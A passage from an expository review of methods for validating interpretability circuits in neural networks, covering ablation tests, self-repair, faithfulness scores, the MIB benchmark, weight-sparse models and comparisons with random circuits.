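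*DifFRACT* applies a similar test to an image generator, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps and processes the image and the prompt text in separate streams. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They ablated each one at a single position in the original model and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29. This gives 870 ordered pairs per graph, but at most 435 can show an effect, because a feature can only influence features that come later in the computation.

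Attention could change in these experiments, so direct edges could fail the test. In that respect, the test was stricter than the one on 18L, although the graphs came from the researchers' own case studies rather than a random sample. Measuring the target's input can also reveal connections that measuring its activity would miss. For example, an ablation might raise a suppressed feature's input from −5 to −1 while its activity stays at zero.

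Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tested graphs of conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their features each describe a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant), which keeps the graphs fairly small. They compared these graphs with graphs built from two other kinds of feature. For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in a graph, they added a fixed amount of the source feature at every token of its turn and measured the target's input. With 300 conversations and three kinds of feature, this came to 36,000 experiments.

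| Test | Pairs compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18L | Features in the graphs for 20 prompts | 0.72 (average) |
| *DifFRACT*, main model, image features | Top 30 features in each of 51 graphs | 0.69 (median) |
| *DifFRACT*, main model, text features | Top 30 features in each of 35 graphs | 0.56 (median) |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[dev], image features | Top features in each of 80 graphs | 0.64 (median) |
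| *DifFRACT*, SD3.5-medium, image features | Top features in each of 80 graphs | 0.57 (median) |
| Der and colleagues, conversations | 40 strongest edges in each graph | Falls as conversations lengthen |

Correlations for individual graphs varied widely around the medians, ranging from 0.32 to 0.90 for the main image model. As the image took shape, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in FLUX.1[dev] but fell from 0.68 to 0.50 in SD3.5-medium, so the steps that the graphs describe best differ between these models.

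In the conversation study, nearly 100% of the edges had the correct sign, but a very strong edge is likely to keep the correct sign even with a moderate error. Der and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations in longer conversations to the build-up of effects that a linear approximation leaves out. Completeness and replacement scores rose as conversations got longer, so high scores don't mean that the edges will predict interventions well.

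Some of the disagreement may come from the test, because an edge's weight depends on the source's activity but the test perturbed every feature by the same amount. Suppose one source has an activity of 10 and raises the target by 0.1 per unit, while another has an activity of 1 and raises it by 0.5 per unit. Their edges have weights of 1 and 0.5, but adding one unit to each source raises the target by 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, so the order reverses even though both edges are correct.

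### What a high correlation leaves open

A rank correlation summarises all the edges together, so it can be high when the most important ones are wrong. For $n$ edges without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between an edge's predicted and actual rank. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and puts the ten most important ones at the very bottom but has all the others in the right order. Each of the ten is 990 places too low, and each of the other 990 edges is ten places too high. The squared differences add up to 9.9 million, which gives a correlation of 0.94. With a correlation of 0.72, the 49 most important edges could all be at the bottom.

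The scatter plots for 18L make such an extreme case unlikely there, but a reader who sees only the correlation can't rule it out. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation has the opposite weakness, because a few large effects can dominate it. Its medians in the main image model were 0.78 for image features and 0.76 for text features, higher than the rank correlations. Predicted effects matched actual effects well for the strongest pairs, but weaker pairs with similar predicted effects could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

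The choice of edges to test also limits what researchers can find. Testing the 40 strongest edges can reveal spurious ones, but not connections that the graph leaves out. *DifFRACT* checks weak pairs as well as strong ones, though only among 30 features that the graph already ranks highly. Researchers could ablate every class of connection in the fly-vision model, but in the study by Der and colleagues, a complete graph of one 14-turn conversation has 10.4 million edges.

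Testing random samples of missing edges would help, but the samples would have to be large. If researchers tested 300 randomly chosen pairs without an edge and found no effect in any of them, up to about 1% of such pairs could still be connected, at a 95% confidence level. Among 10 million such pairs, that would be up to about 100,000 hidden edges.

### When other parts compensate

A real edge can fail the test because other parts of the model make up for the missing signal. Suppose A is 1, B = ReLU(1 − A), and C = A + B. Normally B is 0 and C is 1. Ablating A raises B to 1, so C stays at 1 and the edge from A to C appears unused. Ablating B alone also has no effect, but ablating both lowers C to 0.

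*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so might be expected to create backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour, known as self-repair, across several families of models. Self-repair usually restored only part of the lost effect, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

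Rescaling can cause some self-repair even if no component responds to the removal of a signal. Removing one signal can reduce the norm of the residual stream, so rescaling amplifies the remaining signals more. Rushing and Nanda identify changes in rescaling as one cause of self-repair, but in the effects that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5%.

Ablation can be badly misleading, as the Mary-and-John task shows. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the gap between the two names' scores, initially 2.57, changes by only 0.28 when the three main heads that copy the right name are ablated, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

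Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can have exactly the same activity, sensitivity and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then measures how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The method must start with a list of the main components. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it ranked the backup higher only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

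Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups wait to be activated. They argue that many of these components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablating the signal removes the cause of that opposition. Of 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. An attribution graph could show a component that already opposes the signal as part of a negative path, but it would omit an inactive backup. Both kinds of component may exist, since Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for true and false, and their proportions may not hold elsewhere.

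An inhibitory edge can also appear to have no effect because nothing else is promoting its target. In the image generator, a feature for dogs has strong negative edges to features for cats. Reversing the dog feature produced no cats in 36 images of dogs, and suppressing the other dog features produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined experiment also used weaker factors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the edges, but it supports a connection that didn't show in the output when researchers reversed the feature alone.

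Holding the rest of the model fixed prevents it from compensating. After removing the main heads in the Mary-and-John task, Gong and colleagues froze the heads their method had identified, keeping them at their normal outputs, and the gap between the names fell sharply. But if too much is frozen, direct edges again pass the test almost automatically. Researchers therefore need to run the experiment both with and without freezing. If the target changes only when the likely backups are frozen, the edge is probably real and self-repair is hiding it.

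## Running the circuit alone: faithfulness scores and their weaknesses

Changing one feature at a time can mislead because the rest of the model may compensate. Researchers can instead test a whole circuit by keeping its edges and ablating everything else. If the model still does the task, the circuit is sufficient for it. The usual example is the Mary-and-John task, or indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small.

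### The test and its score

Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original sentence but replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with the signal from a corrupted sentence, in which a third name replaces the second "John". A component $v$ then receives

$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u\big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted sentence. Since $u$ may itself receive corrupted signals, a connection missing early in the circuit also affects the later parts.

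The result is a normalised score,

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's preference for "Mary" over "John", $b$ is the full model's preference, and $b'$ is the full model's preference on the corrupted sentence. If the full model's preference is 4, the corrupted one is 0 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 0.75. But if the corrupted sentence swaps the two names, $b'$ may be −4. The same circuit preference of 3 would then score 7/8, or 0.875, so scores with different baselines aren't comparable.

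The choice of what to ablate also affects the score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 paper, ablates only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and leaves all attention heads and earlier layers intact, but its baseline ablates every head and MLP neuron. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero, because the intact parts may still contribute to performance.

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and score at least 0.85. Later papers, such as *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), use 0.85 as the cut-off for calling a circuit faithful. The size of the circuit depends heavily on this cut-off. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small further on ordinary web text and found that the IOI circuit needed 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges to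 score 0.85, 4,000 to score 0.90 and 16,000 to score 0.95. These are the first sizes that passed on a coarse grid, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the last few percent of the score evidently depend on a large part of the network. A graph with 1,000 edges counts as faithful but hides those connections.

### What researchers learned in 2024

At the time, researchers often judged a circuit-finding method by how many components its circuits shared with circuits people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this overlap can be misleading. Edge attribution patching, the fast method tested on the fly network, found many of the right components, but its circuits often couldn't do the task.

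One cause is that the method measures the model's sensitivity only at the original input. Suppose the loss is ReLU(1 − $z$), and the signal $z$ is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the original signal with the corrupted one raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the loss is flat at $z$ = 3, so the method estimates no effect. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity at five points between the two inputs. If $z$ is 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 at these points, the slope is −1 at the first and 0 at the others. Multiplying the average slope, −0.2, by the change in $z$, −3, gives an estimate of 0.6.

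On a subject-verb agreement task, the original method's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so Hanna and colleagues deleted those heads. EAP-IG avoided this failure by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at a score of about 0.6, while circuits based on actually ablating each edge quickly passed 0.8.

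Miller and colleagues showed how much a faithfulness score depends on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their IOI circuit. They ablated the heads outside the circuit, which left many edges between the heads inside it, including some missing from their diagram. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the average score rose to nearly 150%. The circuit's output favored the correct name by a wider margin than the full model's did, so the ablation had removed connections that reduce this margin.

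Scores on individual prompts varied even more, with some above 10,000%. The average therefore depends on how researchers calculate it. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Averaging the scores for each prompt, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%.

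The results also depended on the replacement values. One circuit in a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit worked when Miller and colleagues replaced the other edges' signals with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used signals from other prompts. An average mostly removes information, while a signal from a prompt about another athlete makes the model more likely to name that athlete's sport.

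Miller and colleagues concluded that a task has no single correct circuit until researchers specify the ablation. Their tests on Tracr models, whose programs are known, gave a clear example. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuits using zero ablation but searched for them by replacing signals with those from other inputs, and the search methods seemed fairly weak. When the definition and the search used the same ablation and all the methods ablated edges, three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

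### Scores for a single prompt

The normalised score divides by the difference between the full model's preferences on the original and corrupted inputs, so it becomes unstable when that difference is small. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports this problem on multiple-choice exam questions. On one question about marketing, the full model's preference for the right answer was −0.04 on the original input and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit's was 0.10. The score was about 2.15, although the circuit favoured the right answer and the model didn't. On another question the score was −1.57.

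Their alternative subtracts the size of the error from 1 and never goes below zero:

$$NDF = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{b-m}{b-b'}\right|, 1\right).$$

Both of those circuits score 0 on this measure. It makes averages over many questions more meaningful, but it still compares only outputs.

Wu and Barez found circuits with 1.3% of the edges of a small Llama model that, by this score, recovered about 60% of its behaviour on an exam question. EAP-IG alone had needed about a quarter of the edges to beat a random selection on astronomy questions. Wu and Barez had noticed that a paraphrase sometimes gave a better circuit than the question itself, so they sampled several candidates and kept the best. Such a search shows that a small sufficient circuit exists, but choosing the best of many candidates also favours circuits that match the output by luck.

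### The benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the prompts, corrupted inputs and scores so that researchers can compare methods. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It scores each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

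The benchmark has two scores because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. If $F(k)$ is the normalised score of a circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, then

$$CPR = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 |1-F(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits are from the full model, so zero is best. If a method's circuits score 1.4 over half of the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as if every circuit matched the full model, but CMD is 0.4.

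*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives CMD for three existing methods. The first two are both edge attribution patching, but one estimates the effect of replacing signals with averages, and the other estimates the effect of replacing them with signals from corrupted inputs, as the benchmark does.

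| Task and model | Patching, averages | Patching, corrupted inputs | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easy science, Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hard science, Llama 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On IOI and arithmetic, the best methods have almost no room to improve. The competition's best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.02, only slightly better than the existing methods. The highest CPR for that task and model, 2.43, came from a combination of four methods described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). Hard science questions leave more room for improvement, but none of the new methods had results on them.

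A method with a near-perfect CMD may still pick the wrong edges. The benchmark also includes a small model with a planted IOI circuit, which it uses to measure how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. EAP-IG does so 71% of the time, and patching with averages does so 78% of the time, even though its CMD scores on real models are worse. The comparison is indirect because the planted model differs from the real ones, but it gives no evidence that methods that match outputs better also find edges better.

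High CPR can also come from leaving edges out. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma 2, but a CMD of only 0.04. These figures must describe different selections of edges, because an average score of 3.20 would put CMD at 2.20 or more. The selection with the high CPR presumably omits edges that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD for penalizing methods that correctly rank a strong negative edge near the top. Such a method will include the edge in a small circuit, which lowers the circuit's performance and makes CMD worse.

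The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a newer attribution method on it, but noted that the benchmark's nodes are whole heads and MLPs, much larger than the neurons in the paper's own circuits.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness scores both to search for circuits and to evaluate the final result, so the scores need to rank candidates correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for IOI and three other tasks in real language models. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with output probabilities closer to the full model's also gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, the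 worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

Most of these mistakes were small, and choosing circuits by the score lowered agreement by an average of 0.9 to 2 percentage points. The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, since a tiny change in probability can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. The losses were much larger with zero ablation. On a task about completing a range of years, with circuits made by editing a published one, the worse circuit scored better in 53.4% of pairs, and choosing by the score lowered agreement by about 25 percentage points on average.

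Geng and colleagues think the cause is that ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the parts that remain. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals that the circuits received from outside. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the corrections also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the outside signals, grouped by receiving component, was enough. Some success was likely because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, but the result supports their explanation. It also means a circuit can depend on a few connections that its graph leaves out.

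### Five edges, or no recovery

Some recent results look much better than the IOI scores. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models rate texts from 1 to 5. They started with a corrupted run and restored the original signals on the highest-ranked edges. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between the original and corrupted runs. For Gemma 3 27B judging the quality of chatbot replies, five edges were enough.

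The smaller Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness score stayed near zero on that task and on restaurant reviews, no matter how many of the ranked edges Feldhus and colleagues restored. Llama 3.1 recovered part of the difference on the reviews, then lost some of it as they restored more edges. They link the Gemma failures to circuits that overlap with those for factual knowledge. The method may also have ranked the wrong edges highest, so these failures don't show that no small circuit exists.

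The successes are weaker evidence of a complete mechanism than they seem, because a restored edge can carry the result of a computation done elsewhere. Suppose A computes a judgment, B passes it on and C writes the rating. Restoring the edge from B to C to its original value recovers the rating even if the edge from A to B remains corrupted. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the test, B would recompute its output from the corrupted input, so leaving out the edge from A to B would lower the score. Five edges may therefore show where a finished judgment reaches the output, but not how the model formed it.

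### Weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues tried to make small circuits easier to find by changing the model. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

For each task, a learned mask keeps some nodes and replaces the rest with their average activity on the training data. Training the mask minimises both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. At equal task loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model of similar ability.

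The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does fail to close long nested lists correctly, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment can make it close a simple list twice. The dilution also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The pruning never used such inputs, so these confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than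 a low loss on the original task.

A researcher later replicated the approach on simple English stories and found reasons to distrust the pruning. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified IOI task with "him" and "her", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks, but only some did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

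The researcher then made a nonsense version of the first task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The first task needed only about ten nodes for a similar loss, so the method does distinguish the two to some extent. But it still produced a neat explanation for a behaviour that there was no reason to expect from the original model.

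Some components also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. In one pronoun circuit, the attention head attended evenly to all the words, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond to names. In an IOI circuit, one node was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. In both cases, a graph of the circuit would include the component but misrepresent what it does in the full model.

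The IOI circuits also generalised badly. In the training prompts, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or pick the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model completed 81% of such prompts correctly. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule.

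These results don't show that the string-closing or bracket circuits are wrong. The replication used different tasks and mostly set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed around 100 nodes. The evidence concerns the pruning, so weight-sparse training could still be useful with a better way to extract circuits.

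Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It requires that any node outside the circuit can take a value from any other input without harming performance, and that values claimed to have the same meaning are interchangeable. They defended using averages by arguing that pushing a model outside its normal range should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but pruning searches through many ablations for the ones that help. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, also warns that a high score can be an artefact of the reward that guided the search.

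### Ablations that cancel

Pruning can delete parts of a model that have large effects, as long as those effects cancel. Suppose four nodes add 2, 4, 3 and −7 to the model's preference for the right answer, for a total of 2. A circuit that keeps only the first node also gives 2, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score with a quarter of the nodes. But the other three nodes matter, because removing the last one alone would raise the preference to 9.

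Ablating only some of the excluded nodes exposes the problem. There are eight ways to choose which of the three to ablate:

| Excluded nodes left in place | Preference |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| −7 | −5 |
| 4 and 3 | 9 |
| 4 and −7 | −1 |
| 3 and −7 | −2 |
| All | 2 |

The model gets the answer wrong in three of the eight cases. If the excluded nodes were irrelevant, the preference would be 2 in every row. Random ablation during pruning would therefore make the search keep these nodes. But the average of the eight preferences is still 2, so the test has to penalise each error separately.

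Researchers who break a model's weights into simpler parts have run into the same problem, so they use random ablations. They have also trained an adversary to pick the most damaging combination of ablations. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch, because if it chose separately for each input, it could exploit noise to make a good circuit fail. Both approaches will tend to give larger circuits, since nodes whose effects usually cancel out have to stay.

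Rescaling can also let pruning remove real connections without lowering the score. Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.1 towards the right answer, and the residual stream has a length of 10. Together the nodes write 2, which the model divides by the length to get 0.2. A circuit with only two of these nodes writes 0.2, but if ablation shrinks the stream to a length of 1, the result is still 0.2. The other 18 connections become hidden edges. In the replication, fixing the rescaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model and worsened it in another, so rescaling wasn't the only problem.

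### Ablating the circuit itself

The reverse test ablates the circuit and keeps its complement, which is everything outside it. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit is necessary. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports this as

$$N = \frac{b - m_{ablated}}{b - b'},$$

where $m_{ablated}$ is the model's preference without the circuit. A value of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as corrupting the whole input.

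This test can reveal backups that the first one misses. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, A and B, and both are 1. A circuit containing only A gives the full output, so $F$ is 1. Ablating A doesn't change the output, because B is still 1, so $N$ is 0. Korznikov and colleagues found cases like this in their model of children's stories. On average across 16 prompts, circuits of 20 neurons almost exactly reproduced the probability of the right word. Ablating these circuits usually cut that probability to about an eighth, but for words such as "mirror" and "read" much of it remained.

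A collapse in performance after ablation is less informative if the ablation would damage almost any task. When Feldhus and colleagues set the components shared by their judging circuits to zero, the models' ratings collapsed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge also fell, from 78% to 48%. Ablating the same number of random components lowered it further, to about 20%. The circuit therefore matters more for judging than for knowledge, but it isn't separate from the rest of the model.

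The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. But even a circuit with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity can contain spurious edges. The complete model passes both tests, since keeping all of it changes nothing and ablating all of it destroys the behaviour. Likewise, adding 60 useless edges to a correct 40-edge circuit leaves $F$ and $N$ at 1.

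Researchers therefore also want circuits to be minimal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures this as the share of the model's edges that a circuit contains. A small share limits the number of spurious edges but doesn't show which edges are spurious. Removing each edge in turn is a more direct test, but if two edges can substitute for each other, a search may delete one and make the other look like the only route.

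Completeness means that a circuit leaves out nothing important, including parts that work against the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested it by making the same random ablations in the circuit and in the full model. If nothing is missing, the two should respond alike. Hanna and colleagues consider that this test takes a lot of computation and say it is unclear which ablations to choose. The test would reveal the missing backup, because ablating A leaves the full model's output at 1 but lowers the circuit's to 0.

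All of these tests compare outputs, so they can miss a node whose meaning changes when the rest of the model is removed. Researchers can check for this by recording each node's activity in the isolated circuit and in the intact model, as the replication did with the gender nodes. If a node responds to female names in one and male names in the other, an edge into it doesn't describe the original model, even if the circuit performs well.

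## Comparison with random circuits and repeated searches

A faithfulness score of 0.85 is good evidence for a circuit only if other circuits of the same size rarely score as well. Researchers can check this by scoring random circuits of that size. They can also repeat the search with new prompts or settings, since an edge that appears in only one of several searches may reflect the sample rather than the model.

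### Tests against chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the comparison with random circuits into formal tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two are the known circuits of Tracr models. Two come from GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and the circuit for Greater-Than, a task that involves completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two come from small transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit supplies the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

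The sufficiency test compares a published circuit $C$ with random circuits $R$. Its null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\; P\big(D(C) < D(R)\big) < q,$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between a circuit's task score and the full model's, and $q$ is a target quantile, here 0.9. Under the null hypothesis, the published circuit is closer to the model than fewer than 90% of random circuits are. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to reject this at the 0.05 level. A circuit that beats exactly 90% in the long run would win 96 or more comparisons about 2% of the time, but 95 or more about 6% of the time.

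The difficulty of the test depends on the reference distribution, the rule that generates the random circuits. Shi and colleagues add random paths from input to output until a circuit has a chosen number of edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat those with 30%. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can include most of the model and still lack part of nearly every large circuit. If a random circuit includes each edge independently with a probability of 0.9, it contains all of a given set of ten edges 35% of the time, but all of a given set of 100 only about three times in 100,000.

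The partial necessity test removes the circuit and compares the damage with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits built from the edges outside it. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. For IOI and Greater-Than, corrupting the published circuit did more damage than corrupting the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

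They also set three stricter standards. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. For independence, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one would. Nobody knows which edges are irrelevant, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges, $e'$. If $\delta$ is the average change in the score when an edge is removed, the null hypothesis for an edge $e$ in the circuit is

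$$H_0:\; P\big(\delta(e) > \delta(e')\big) > 0.9.$$

Rejecting it marks $e$ as unnecessary.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass in this table means only that the test found no significant violation, which is more likely when the test is weak or has little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test even though it can lose a few edges without becoming less faithful. The random edges in that model had almost no effect, so a circuit edge needed only a tiny effect to exceed theirs.

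Removing about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Some of these edges may be backups, but others are probably spurious.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Many studies use a much easier comparison, testing a circuit against random sets with the same number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and ran each search three times with new words. All 75 resulting circuits beat all 100 random sets of the same size.

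These random sets of edges did not have to be connected, so they had little chance of working. In the largest model, a circuit has about 2.8% of the 80,581 edges. If the task needs one path of four edges, a random set the size of the circuit would contain the whole path less than once in a million tries. A circuit would therefore almost certainly beat all 100 random sets even if it consisted of those four edges and 2,000 useless ones.

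Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used a similar baseline in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They looked for circuits that favour a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing, such as a storm, after "The bridge was flooded by the". In four models, their circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random edges. Since the circuits were chosen for reaching 85%, the random edges must have scored near zero.

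Random paths are a harder comparison than random edges because they connect the input to the output, and near-copies of the circuit are harder still. The copying study kept the edges that appeared for all five sets of words, which recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found for only one set raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 to 3 points. This is better evidence that the added edges contribute to the circuit's accuracy, although they had no effect without the shared ones. A circuit can also be compared with rewired versions that keep each component's number of incoming and outgoing edges, as the fixed degree sequence model does for people and events. If the circuit outperformed them, that would be evidence that its particular connections matter, and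 not only its choice of components.

A different kind of null model changes the network instead of the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that detected apparent activity in a dead fish. It proposes running the whole method on $B$ networks with the same architecture but randomised weights, and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B+1},$$

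where $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real network and $T_b$ how well one fits random network $b$. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. If the method finds equally convincing explanations in untrained networks, its result for the real one isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

*PhysSAE* (2026) uses this idea to look for physical concepts, rather than circuits, in networks that solve physics equations. Its null models include five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations. A concept has to score above the 95th percentile of these networks' scores. Shuffling a concept's values across positions was far too easy a test. Every concept passed, because shuffling destroys the smoothness of the values.

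The normalised faithfulness score would be unstable for a random, untrained network, because such a network gives Mary and John almost equal probabilities. An unnormalised measure, such as the difference in output probabilities, avoids this problem but may be small for any circuit if the names barely affect the network's outputs.

### How much circuits change between searches

Even if a circuit outperforms random ones, repeating the search may produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) attributed part of this instability to variation between prompts. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

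Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but edges near the cut-off can still swap ranks. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1 and 0.9, and both vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge would have the higher measured average about 24% of the time. A search that can keep only one of them would often keep a different one on new data.

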